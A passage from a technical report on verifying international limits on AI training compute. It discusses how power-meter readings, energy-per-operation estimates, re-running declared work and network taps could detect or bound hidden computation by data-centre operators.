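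This would weaken the cadence without erasing it. In Ko and Zhu's model, power falls to about 70% while the chips communicate. A 90% minimum would reduce that 30% dip to 10%, filling two-thirds of it. The tracker detected every run with partly filled dips, but only in simulation, and nobody has tried it on power from real GB200s with the feature switched on. The feature also wears out after one to two years, depending on use, according to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, though Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable for a chip that typically lasts five years.

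Energy storage could remove the cadence from the supply cable more completely. A battery or capacitor charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they compute, so the load on the grid stays even. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes rack power supplies with capacitors that hold 65 joules per GPU. In a comparison using the same rack and workload, the new supplies smoothed the incoming power and lowered its average peak by 30%.

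How much a store can hide depends on the depth and length of the cycle. If power drops by D watts and the chips compute for a fraction r of each cycle of T seconds, flattening the load completely takes

E = r(1 − r)DT joules.

For a drop of 300 watts, a one-second cycle and r = 0.65, this comes to 68 joules, almost exactly what the capacitors hold. A drop of 800 watts would need 182 joules, and a six-second cycle with the 300-watt drop would need 410. Ignoring losses, the capacitors could therefore nearly erase the shallow one-second rhythm used in the simulations, but not the slower rhythm of a very large run. The facility paper tested filters that partly remove the rhythm, but not energy storage that flattens the load. With a filter that removed 90–100% of the swing around 1.0–1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

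Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest placing a meter between the energy store and the chips, where the power swings remain, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with them. This is simple if the store is a large battery beside the building. But Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage, because storage there protects more of the building's equipment from the swings. The verifier would then have to measure direct current inside the rack, on or near the busbar, and would lose much of the convenience of a building meter.

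Filler work is harder to get around. A second program on the GPU does useless calculations while training is paused. Choukse and colleagues built a version called Firefly that could raise a chip to its full rated power and slowed training by less than 5%. Oracle uses a program that checks every few milliseconds how busy the GPU is and fills the gaps. The company published a demonstration on an artificial load and says the effect on training is negligible.

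Meta has used filler on a much larger scale. Ardestani and colleagues run a small program continuously on each chip. It can draw nearly 800 watts by itself, and it scales back when it detects that it is delaying the real work. They report that it "completely mitigated" the power pulses of a training job on a region-scale cluster while slowing the job by less than 3%. The operator switches it on with a single software setting.

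This weakens the claim that hiding a training run takes a lot of extra resources. The facility paper's most successful disguise needs 93% more compute, whereas Meta's filler reduces speed by less than 3% and wastes electricity. It is unclear how well the filler would work against the tracker, which can find weak rhythms when little else varies. If Meta judged the filler's effect from its ordinary rack readings, which average over a second, it could have missed a small remaining swing near 1 Hz that a faster meter would show. Running the tracker on a cluster with the filler switched on and off would settle this, and would need only a modest meter and the operator's permission.

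If the filler erases the cadence, moving the meter closer to the chips won't restore it, because the chip itself draws the extra power. A flat load might still arouse suspicion in a hall that supposedly serves users, since user requests come and go. But an honest operator might run the same filler to meet grid requirements, and bulk inference can keep chips steadily busy without it. A fast probe on the chip's supply cable might still detect the optimizer update despite the filler, but neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included such filler among their disguises.

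## Estimating the compute used from metered energy

An operator can smooth out the regular power swings of a training run, but every operation still uses energy. A verifier who knows the energy used per operation can therefore estimate from a meter reading how many operations the chips performed. This requires only a running total of energy, which a slow, cheap meter can supply. But the energy used per operation varies widely with the chip's workload, which the operator controls.

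### From joules to operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham derive the relation in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* from the physics of switching. A chip's logic consists of billions of transistors, and each time one switches, it charges or discharges a tiny capacitance. If C is the total capacitance, α the fraction of it that switches at each tick of the clock, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency, this activity draws

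P(switching) = αCV²f.

If the chip completes n operations per tick, its operation rate F equals nf. Replacing f with F/n gives

P(switching) = rF, where r = αCV²/n.

Here r is the energy per operation, usually a few picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). The clock frequency cancels because doubling it doubles both the power and the number of operations per second.

The chip also draws power when it computes nothing, partly because its transistors leak current. Adding this overhead, P₀, gives

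P = rF + P₀.

Over a period, power adds up to energy E, the operation rate to a total of Q operations, and the overhead to E₀. Therefore

Q = (E − E₀) / r,

where r is now the average over all the operations in the period. For example, a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second at 2 pJ each spends 200 watts on them. If it draws 280 watts in total, the other 80 are overhead. But the verifier's meter gives only the 280 watts, which would fit equally well with half as many operations at 4 pJ each.

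### What an operation costs on an A100

Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured r on one NVIDIA A100 by multiplying pairs of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. Each multiplication takes 2 × 2,048³ operations, or about 17 billion, so they knew the count exactly. They repeated the multiplication for about 1.5 seconds at a time and divided the energy used by the number of operations. They did this for 60 combinations of number format, operand values (the numbers in the matrices) and location of the data. The table shows how much each factor changed r when the others stayed the same.

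| Factor | Cheapest to most expensive | Change in energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point | 13.5-fold |
| Operand values | All zeros to values whose bits flip every time | 1.88-fold |
| Data locality | On-chip cache to main memory | 1.04-fold |
| Supply voltage | 10% below to 10% above normal | About 1.5-fold (assumed) |

The energy used ranged from 0.786 pJ for 8-bit integers (int8) that were all zero to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit floating-point numbers (fp32) with the most energy-intensive values. Within fp16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.

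Number format affects the energy per operation most because wider numbers need larger circuits. The A100 also performs ordinary fp32 arithmetic outside its Tensor Cores, at a peak of 19.5 trillion operations a second, compared with 312 trillion for fp16. The chip's overhead energy is therefore spread over far fewer operations in fp32.

Operand values affect energy use because a circuit uses energy when its bits change. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that a GPU's power depended less on the values themselves than on how they changed from one row or column to the next. A matrix filled with one repeated number drew far less power than a random one. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes another A100 test, in which random values raised average power by 67% and slowed the calculation by about 4%. This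 implies about 1.7 times the energy per operation, close to the 1.88 in the table.

The effect of data locality is small only because large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times. Fetching a number from main memory costs about a hundred times as much as fetching it from memory on the chip, so work with little reuse is much more expensive. Decode is the obvious example. Take an H200 that serves one user with an 8-billion-parameter model and draws 500 watts. Its memory speed limits it to about 300 tokens a second, and each token takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations, so each operation costs at least

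500 / (300 × 1.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 100 pJ.

That is five times the highest energy per operation in the A100 tests. Serving many users at once lowers the energy per operation. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 256, energy per generated token fell by a factor of 17 to 72. The number of operations per token changes little, so energy per operation must have fallen by roughly as much.

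Voltage is the least certain entry. The researchers could not fix the clock on their test platform, so they took the 10% range from general knowledge of chips and calculated (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5. Clock speed also affects the estimate through voltage, since chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster. An operator can lower r by slowing the chip, but each operation then takes longer and uses more overhead energy. Wang and colleagues tested six clock speeds from 345 to 1,980 MHz on an H100 serving a language model and found that energy per token was lowest at 1,200 MHz.

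### Overhead, and what the A100 figures include

Kimpson, Baker and Graham also measured the A100 while it was idle. It drew 62.9 watts before any program had used it and 96.2 watts just after heavy work, and its power draw then fell to 76.5 watts over the next few readings. The overhead depends on what the chip did recently, so subtracting one fixed number would leave an error of up to 33 watts per chip.

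The range from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ already includes this overhead, because the researchers divided the total energy by the number of operations. A verifier who applied those figures to a busy chip and then subtracted overhead would count the overhead twice. For a chip that is idle part of the time, the verifier needs the marginal energy, which is the energy that one more operation adds. The researchers measured it by running more and more matrix multiplications within a fixed ten-second window. With all-zero operands, each extra operation used 0.53 pJ in int8 and 0.77 pJ in fp16.

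Real AI work uses more energy per operation. The researchers took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted most of its arithmetic to int8 and ran it on real text. Each extra operation used 2.54 or 3.21 pJ, depending on the shape of the input. This is about five or six times as much as multiplying zeros in the same format, and more than in any of the fp16 matrix tests. A plausible reason is that a real layer includes steps that move a lot of data but do little arithmetic.

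All of these figures come from the A100's own energy counter. NVIDIA does not publish the counter's accuracy, so the researchers assumed it was accurate to within 5%. They repeated the matrix tests on three more A100s, and the limits of the ranges agreed to within 2–3%, so individual cards of the same model seem similar. The figures may not apply to an H100 or a newer chip, and nobody has yet checked them with the kind of external meter a verifier would use.

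### A megawatt for a day

Suppose a hall of A100s draws one megawatt for a day, counting only the chips. A watt is one joule per second, so the energy is

10⁶ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁰ joules, or 86.4 gigajoules.

Dividing by the A100 figures gives the number of operations if the chips were busy all day. Comparing the differences with a treaty limit helps show whether they matter. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains a proposal to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

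| Assumed work | Energy per operation | Operations in a day | Days to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32, most expensive values | 19.5 pJ | 4.4 × 10²¹ | 226 |
| fp16, most expensive values | 2.19 pJ | 3.9 × 10²² | 25 |
| fp16, zeros | 1.10 pJ | 7.9 × 10²² | 13 |
| int8, zeros | 0.786 pJ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9 |

Without knowing the number format, the verifier can't tell whether the hall would reach the banned amount of compute in nine days or in more than seven months. Knowing that all the work was in fp16 reduces the uncertainty to a factor of two, or about three if the operator can also vary the voltage.

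An honest operator's work would probably use energy per operation near the high end of the fp16 range. In the A100 tests, random and realistic values used about as much energy as the pattern that researchers had designed to flip every bit. Multiplying zeros uses less energy but produces nothing useful. However, a verifier who suspects cheating can't assume the higher figure, because the operator might run its declared work with less energy per operation and use the energy saved for something else.

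Counting the chips narrows the estimate slightly. If each A100 draws its limit of 400 watts, one megawatt supplies 2,500 of them. At their published peak speed, they could perform at most 6.7 × 10²² fp16 operations in a day, which rules out the top of the fp16 range.

Overhead matters more when the chips are less busy. If the same 2,500 chips drew only 400 kilowatts, overhead could account for 157 to 240 kilowatts of that. That would leave 160 to 243 kilowatts for computation, so the compute estimate would be uncertain by a factor of 1.5 even if the verifier knew exactly how much energy each additional operation uses.

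With a building meter, the verifier also has to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total power to the power of its computing equipment, accounts for much of this load. Epoch AI cites an average PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in the United States in 2023 and 1.43 for all data centres. In a building that draws one megawatt, the computing equipment would use 877 kilowatts at a PUE of 1.14 and 699 kilowatts at 1.43, and the chips would use only part of that. PUE also changes with the weather, and the operator controls the cooling system, so the verifier would do better to meter the racks or the chips directly.

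### Operations executed and FLOP that count

An energy reading can at best show how many operations the chips executed. A training threshold usually applies to the operations the training method requires, about 6ND for a model with N weights trained on D tokens. The two counts can differ considerably.

Recomputation is a common reason that metered energy overstates the compute counted toward a threshold. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them can take more memory than the chip has, so developers often discard most of them and calculate them again when needed. If the chip repeats the whole forward pass, it executes an extra 2ND operations, which raises the total from 6ND to 8ND. The energy-based estimate would then be a third too high. Work lost in a crash, abandoned experiments and padding added to short texts also use energy without contributing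 to the final model.

An agreement has to specify which operations count. Int8 arithmetic involves no floating-point operations, so a limit on FLOP alone might leave a loophole. Executive Order 14110 avoided this by counting "integer or floating-point operations". An agreement could also limit executed operations instead of useful ones. That would be easier to compare with a meter reading, but it would penalise operators who use recomputation to save memory.

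Useful FLOP are easier to estimate from chip time. Epoch AI multiplies together the number of chips, the length of the run, each chip's peak rate and the utilisation, which is the share of the peak rate that goes to useful work. For example, OpenAI trained iGPT-L, one version of its image model ImageGPT, for about 2,500 V100-days. With a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, this comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

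Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%. At those rates, the hall of 2,500 A100s would perform 2.0–3.4 × 10²² useful FLOP a day in fp16, about half the energy-based estimate. Most of this gap arises because the matrix tests kept the chip unusually busy with arithmetic. A chip that draws 400 watts at 40% utilisation spends 3.2 pJ on each useful FLOP, rather than 1.10–2.19 pJ.

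If an honest operator runs one large training job, metered energy adds little to a count of chip-hours. Utilisation of 30–50% makes the chip-hour estimate uncertain by a factor of about 1.7, while the energy estimate is uncertain by a factor of two when the number format is known. Energy is more useful when the verifier doesn't know how long the chips were working, because idle chips draw much less power.

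### Estimators for a cooperative operator

The estimate improves a great deal if the operator reveals what it is running. Wang and colleagues found that the energy of a training step closely follows the number of FLOP it requires. They modelled energy per token as

c₁N + c₂S + c₃/B,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, S the length of the text sequences and B the number of tokens in a step. The last term represents costs that are the same for every step, so larger batches spread them more thinly. The formula also worked well for model sizes, sequence lengths and batch sizes that the researchers had left out when fitting it. A verifier who trusted the declared settings could calculate the energy of one step, divide the total by it, and so count the steps.

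Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, studied the link between power and utilisation in nearly 3,000 training runs on six GPU models. They used model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), defined as

MFU = (tokens per second × useful FLOP per token) / peak FLOP per second.

MFU leaves out recomputation, so it measures the quantity that training thresholds are usually based on. When arithmetic limited the speed, power rose roughly linearly with MFU. With one line per GPU model, the predicted power was off by about 10% on average. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, but that error was measured on the same data used to fit the lines.

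Enskat and Wiesner wanted to predict power from utilisation, whereas a verifier would have to estimate utilisation from power, which magnifies the error. On the A100, power rose by about 4.5 watts for each percentage point of MFU. An 11% error on 307 watts is 34 watts, or 7.5 percentage points of MFU. For a run at 28% utilisation, the compute estimate would be off by more than a quarter. The problem is worse on the L4, a small chip designed for inference. Its power was the easiest to predict, with an error of 3.5%, because it rose only from 63 watts at 0.5% utilisation to 70 watts at 22.3%. A verifier could therefore infer very little from the L4's power about how much it computed.

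The straight line also fails for small batches. With one text sequence per batch, the A100 drew 189 watts at 0.4% utilisation. With 128 sequences, it drew 307 watts at 28.1%. Each useful operation therefore used roughly 40 times as much energy in the small batch. An estimator fitted to efficient training would badly overestimate the compute used by such a job.

Two smaller experiments were designed with treaty verification in mind. Both combine power with other readings from the machine to estimate training FLOP, and both start from essentially the same formula:

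FLOP = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − fixed overhead) / energy per FLOP.

The researcher fitted the constants to training workloads with a known FLOP count, then tested the formula on others. The program ran in the background and used GPU utilisation to detect when a job began and ended.

The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an NVIDIA GPU and a maximum power of 25 watts. Its power sensor measures the GPU and the main processor together, and another reading shows how often the memory is active. The researcher selected 21 workloads that kept the GPU busy at least 80% of the time, all in fp32. In each of 200 random splits, the researcher fitted the constants on 14 workloads and tested them on the other 7. The average error was 4.5%, but 59% of the splits included at least one workload with an error above 10%.

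The second used a workstation with two V100s, a data-centre chip several generations old, and 88 fp16 workloads. The program also recorded traffic on the link between the two GPUs. The formula's median error was 15.1% with all the readings and 12.9% with power alone. Replacing the formula with a small neural network brought the error down to 10.4%. The power-only result is encouraging because an external meter can supply only the power readings. But the workloads were all variations on one training script that processed random tokens instead of real text, a much narrower range of work than a data centre runs.

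The researcher then tried to fool the V100 estimators while using at most twice the normal GPU time. Capping the chips' power had no noticeable effect, as the basic relation would suggest, because capped chips draw less power but take longer. Unusual numbers of attention heads (parallel parts of a transformer layer) and very large batches worked better. The strongest method raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the FLOP estimate was 41% too low. With that error, a run of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would appear to be at MIRI's limit. The neural network had been the most accurate estimator on ordinary workloads, but it was also the easiest to fool. It is unclear whether a model would learn well with such unusual settings.

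Six-second pauses also made the program count one training run as four separate jobs. The total energy stayed the same, so this would not affect a limit on the whole data centre. But it could let a run exceed a limit on individual runs undetected, because an energy total doesn't show which jobs belong together.

These tests assumed considerable honesty from the operator. The simulated cheat controlled the GPUs but could not alter the readings, even though they came from software on the same machine. It also used only fp16 and the kind of training the researcher had fitted the estimators to. An operator could perform more operations with the same energy by switching to a more energy-efficient number format. The same person designed the estimators and the attacks, so a determined opponent might well find a better attack.

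If the operator's software is trustworthy, there are more direct methods than measuring energy. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates utilisation from the clock frequency and a counter that records how active the Tensor Cores are, without a power reading. The method works across different kinds of jobs without changes to their code, which makes it practical for a company monitoring its own chips.

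## How much hidden compute an energy reading cannot exclude

An operator can hide work by running its declared work with less energy than the verifier has to allow for, then using the difference for other computation. The total energy use stays within what the declared work alone might have used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates β, the largest amount of hidden work that an energy reading can't exclude, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the same time. If β is 0.1 for a chip monitored for ten days, the operator may have hidden up to one day of full-speed computation.

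Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume that nobody can falsify the meter, that its random noise averages out, and that the operator ran everything it declared. An operator that declared work it never did could use that energy for hidden work, and the total would look the same. The operator controls everything else, including the number format, the operand values, the clock speed and what the chip does when idle.

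### Spare energy and spare time

Hidden work can only add to the energy total, so the verifier raises an alarm only if the total is too high. The most that an honest operator could use is

E(max) = r(high) × Q + E₀(high),

where Q is the number of declared operations, r(high) the most energy that each could need, and E₀(high) the largest possible overhead. A cheating operator keeps both as low as it can, at r(low) and E₀(low). If each hidden operation needs r(hidden), the energy saved pays for at most

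[(r(high) − r(low)) × Q + E₀(high) − E₀(low)] / r(hidden)

hidden operations.

To get β, the researchers divide this by the chip's capacity, which is the number of operations it could do in the period at its published peak speed in the declared number format. Let h be the declared work as a share of that capacity. The energy limit becomes s·h + b, with

s = (r(high) − r(low)) / r(hidden),

b = (P₀(high) − P₀(low)) / (r(hidden) × F),

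where P₀ is the overhead power and F the peak speed. The first term grows with the declared work, because the verifier is unsure how much energy each declared operation took. The second comes from uncertainty about overhead and applies even if the operator declares nothing.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, so at most 1 − h is free. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, it can amount to no more than (1 − h)·γ. Both limits apply, so

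β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ].

A busy chip offers plenty of spare energy but little spare time, and a lightly used chip the opposite. As long as b is smaller than γ, β peaks where the two limits are equal:

h* = (γ − b)/(s + γ), β* = γ(s + b)/(s + γ).

The operator decides how much work to declare, so the verifier has to plan for β*.

### The headline case

In the main example, an A100 runs declared work in fp16, and the verifier has confirmed the format. Without that check, the range of possible energies per operation would be much wider, and s would be much larger. As s grows, β* approaches γ, which is what the operator could hide if it could use the whole period for hidden compute.

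The measured range for fp16 was 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. The overhead range is 41.2 watts wide, after the researchers stretched it by 5% at each end for meter error. For hidden work they use the cheapest arithmetic they measured, multiplying zeros in int8, and take 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. The A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations a second in fp16 and 624 trillion in int8, so γ is 2. This gives

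s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14,

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 10⁻¹² × 312 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.26,

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16,

at a declared use of 42%.

The 1.16 can be worked out from one second of operation, in which the chip, at 42% use, performs 131 trillion declared operations. The verifier has to allow up to 287 joules for them, but the operator may need only 144. That would leave 143 joules for hidden operations, and low overhead would leave another 41. At 0.51 pJ per operation, those 184 joules could power 361 trillion hidden operations, or 1.16 times what the chip could do in a second of fp16. The chip has just enough time for them, because it can do 361 trillion int8 operations in the remaining 58% of the second.

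β* can exceed one because its unit is a full period of fp16 work, and int8 operations run twice as fast at the published peak speeds. If the hidden work also had to be in fp16, β* would be 0.66. Kimpson, Baker and Graham consider this restriction reasonable when the concern is a secret frontier training run, which would very probably use a 16-bit format. With int8 allowed, β* drops from 1.16 to 0.91 if the published peaks are replaced with the speeds measured in the A100 tests, where int8 ran only 1.25 times as fast as fp16.

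The two limits vary with the amount of declared work as follows:

| Declared work, share of capacity | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

Above 42% of peak speed, the meter reading does not lower the limit on hidden compute, because the time limit is already stricter than the energy limit. Large honest training runs typically reach 30–50% of peak speed, which is where β is highest. Such a run usually keeps its chips occupied nearly all the time, but the formula has to allow for an operator who has found a way to finish the same work at peak speed and has the rest of the time free for hidden work.

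### Between 0.41 and 1.16

In a test on a real A100, a cheating job hid compute equivalent to 0.41 machines and still passed the energy check, which compared it with an honest job that declared the same work. The worst case is at least this large, and a better-designed job might hide more.

The formula sets a maximum for hidden compute. It combines the lowest energy figures for declared work, overhead and hidden work, which a real chip may be unable to achieve together. For example, the lowest overhead was measured on a card that no program had used yet, so it doesn't apply to a chip under heavy load. Real programs also run below the published peak speed, so a cheating operator runs out of time sooner than the formula assumes.

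Even the lower figure is bad for a treaty. Suppose either figure applied to each of the 2,500 A100s in the one-megawatt hall, which together can do at most 6.7 × 10²² fp16 operations a day. The operator could hide 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's proposed limit for a training run, in 36 days at 0.41 or 13 days at 1.16.

### Re-running the declared work

The verifier can lower β* with more evidence or more assumptions. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

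| Added condition | What it changes | β* | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work ran in fp16 | Declared energy range: 1.10–2.19 pJ | 1.16 | The verifier can check |
| Verifier re-runs declared work and knows the clock speed | Width of that range: 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | Partly measured, partly assumed |
| Hidden work needs at least as much energy as the measured transformer blocks | Hidden operation: 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | Assumed |
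| Chip is never in its coldest idle state | Overhead range: 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | Assumed |

The verifier can re-run the declared work on its own A100s to measure how much energy it takes with the data the operator actually used. The operator then can't exploit uncertainty about operand values, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume this is 0.05 pJ per operation, which lowers β* to 0.34.

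The 2–3% spread they found between A100s gives this figure some support. It amounts to 0.02 to 0.04 pJ, which would give a β* of 0.29 to 0.32. But they did not measure how much differences in cooling, firmware or chip model would add. A spread of 0.2 pJ would give a β* of 0.54. Even with a perfect match, β* would be 0.26, because re-running the work does not reduce the uncertainty in overhead.

These results all depend on knowing the clock speed, because a slower clock usually means a lower voltage and less energy per operation. If the verifier re-runs the work at a faster clock than the operator used, it will overestimate the energy that the declared work took, and the operator can use the difference for hidden compute. If the voltage is uncertain by 10% either way, re-running the work only lowers β* from 1.16 to about 1. The verifier also needs to know where the data was stored, though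 this made little difference in the matrix tests.

No method for observing the clock is ready to deploy. The chip could report its own clock speed, but the verifier would need a reporting system that the operator can't alter. The parties could agree on a fixed clock speed, but someone would have to confirm that the operator kept to it. An antenna beside the rack might detect radiation at the clock frequency and its multiples. The verifier could then look up the voltage in a table for that chip, without trusting any of the operator's software. But the verifier would have to isolate the clock signal among many chips, and operators might worry about what else the antenna could pick up.

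Re-running the declared work also measures how long it takes, which the formula does not use. If the best known program for declared work at 42% of capacity keeps the chip busy 80% of the time, only 20% of the time is free, and hidden work, even in int8, could fill at most 0.4 of a machine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham leave a combined energy and time limit to future work. Such a limit would be safe only if the operator had no program much faster than the verifier's.

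### Assuming more about the operator

Re-running cannot reveal what the hidden work was, so the next reduction comes from an assumption about it. The 0.51 pJ figure is for multiplying zeros, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham replace it with the lower of their two results for a real Pythia-6.9B layer, reduced slightly to 2.53 pJ to allow for statistical uncertainty. Each spare joule could then power only a fifth as many hidden operations, and β* falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

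Some useful computation may need less energy than this, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. In their own data, multiplying large fp16 matrices of realistic values took at most 2.19 pJ per operation, including about 0.4 pJ of overhead. A hidden training run made up almost entirely of such multiplications might therefore need only about 1.8 pJ for each extra operation, which would put β* near 0.10. The Pythia tests also only ran a trained model forwards, so they did not measure the energy used by backward passes and optimizer updates.

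The assumption about overhead is easier to defend. In the worst case, the chip is busy with declared or hidden work for the whole period, so it can't be as cold as a card that no program has used. Excluding states that cold narrows the overhead range to 31.3 watts and brings β* to 0.059. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of β*. If the verifier could measure overhead directly through a trusted channel, β* would fall to 0.030.

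An assumption about the operator, unlike a measurement, can become less reliable once the operator knows about it. If an agreement relies on a minimum of 2.53 pJ, an operator who wants to cheat will look for useful work that needs less.

Even a fraction as small as 0.059 can be a lot of compute in a large data centre. It would allow 10²⁴ hidden operations in a little over eight months in the hall of 2,500 A100s, and in less than two weeks with 50,000 A100s.

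### Checking the declaration

The calculation of β relies on the declaration being true, so the verifier needs another way to check it. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running random samples of the declared work on a trusted cluster and comparing the results with the operator's records. A sample could be a prompt and its reply for inference, or the stretch of training between two successive checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during the run).

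Results may not match exactly even when the operator is honest. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which GPUs add numbers depends on their hardware and software. If the verifier accepts small differences, the operator may be able to change its software without the verifier noticing.

For inference, the verifier may not have to accept any. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit if five things stayed the same:

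- the chip model
- the exact weights, in the format used to run them
- the way the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together, known as the batch size

The exceptions he found came from software for some models with integer weights, which added numbers in whatever order they happened to arrive.

The verifier can check the results without using the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces each GPU's rounding. For one of the two main parts of a transformer layer, it matched every intermediate value on four NVIDIA GPU models. If an operator falsified 0.1% of its records, re-running 3,200 randomly chosen sequences would have a 96% chance of exposing it. He estimates that this would take tens to hundreds of processors.

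An exact match would confirm that the declared inference ran in the declared format, which is an assumption behind the 1.16 figure. But it would not be enough to reach 0.34. A program on ordinary processors reproduces a GPU's answers but not its energy use, so the verifier would still need A100s to measure the energy. The verifier would also still need another way to observe clock speed, because clock speed does not affect the rounding.

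Checking the batch size is especially useful when the declared work is inference. The headline case assumes large matrix multiplications, but decode can use far more energy per operation, especially with few requests in progress. An operator could claim to have served users one at a time, actually serve them together, and have most of the energy left for hidden work. Changing the batch size usually changes the rounding, so a re-run could expose the false claim. A re-run could also expose undeclared requests added to a declared batch. These requests might add little to the power reading because the chip has to read the weights anyway.

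This check cannot always distinguish batch sizes. Some batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size had no effect on prefill for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4's software is designed to make results independent of batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software without this feature.

Training is harder to check because backward passes often add numbers in an unpredictable order. His experiments did not include backward passes. Some frontier developers already prefer alternatives with a fixed order because they make training easier to reproduce.

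An operator can also exaggerate its declared work. According to Baker and colleagues, it could declare the same job several times, submit code containing calculations it never ran, or declare inference whose outputs could be predicted with less compute. They suggest looking for near-duplicates, checking the code for calculations whose results go unused, and requiring intermediate results as well as final ones. They expect the unused calculations to be the hardest to deal with. An operator can hide more operations than it falsely declares, because each declared fp16 operation that never ran frees up to 2.19 pJ, enough for four hidden operations of the type that uses the least energy.

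The meter limits how much unexplained computation an operator can do, including any computation used to fake the record of a training run. This makes faking harder because a convincing record may take a lot of computation to produce.

### Watching the network

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable, including data from undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier would keep hashes of all the traffic and could later demand the data behind any of them. A gateway would also rewrite packet headers and even out their timing, so that the operator could not hide messages in either.

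The gateway would not directly prevent hidden work, but it would make it much harder to get the results out. An untapped 100-gigabit-per-second link can transmit a model with 70 billion eight-bit weights in under six seconds. The operator could still serve a secretly trained model from inside the building, so the verifier would also have to re-run samples of the replies to check that they came from the declared model. The gateway exists only as a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small engineering team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

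Taps between servers would show more of the computation. Baker and colleagues estimate that each tap might carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The verifier would therefore have to store samples or analyse the data as it arrived. Taps between chips would have to handle terabytes a second on proprietary connections. In either case, nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from the recorded data that a cluster ran only the declared code.

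Limiting the amount of traffic is much simpler. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested such a limit on two servers with two A100s each in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Training sent about 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text inference averaged around 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, below their proposed limit of one megabyte a second. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded the limit, so an agreement would need an exception for that.

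Such a limit addresses whether hidden work on different chips can add up to one large training run, which β does not cover. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could split a large job into smaller ones that look harmless. But in ordinary training, the pieces have to exchange gradients at every step. For a model with 8 billion weights and two bytes per gradient, one exchange at one megabyte a second would take almost four and a half hours.

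Training methods that communicate less are the main threat to this approach. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one, DiLoCo, with servers exchanging results only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take more than a day to send at the proposed limit. They conclude that the limit still works against DiLoCo, but they expect better algorithms to reduce traffic further. Their traffic figures came from software on the monitored servers, which a dishonest operator could alter. The limit also doesn't restrict training that fits on a single server.

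Cankaya doubts that operation totals would be enough even if they were accurate, because they do not show whether an operator is using an approved model for a banned purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The system he outlines would therefore record evidence that identifies every forward pass and re-run a random sample of them. A power meter could still help show that no large amount of work was missing from those records.

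### From one A100 to a data centre

The β figures apply only to the A100. They combine measurements from several cards on the same cluster with the same driver. The formula would work for other chips if the energy ranges were measured again for each model.

The clock speed also stayed within 3% of the same value during the matrix tests, so even 1.16 is not the worst case for an operator who can change the clock speed. If the voltage could vary by 10% either way for both declared and hidden work, the same formula would give a β* of about 1.5.

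All the energy readings came from the chip's own counter. An external meter would have its own calibration error and, depending on where it was installed, would also measure conversion losses and cooling. On a 400-watt chip, a 3% calibration error is 12 watts, which alone would raise the lowest figure from 0.059 to about 0.074.

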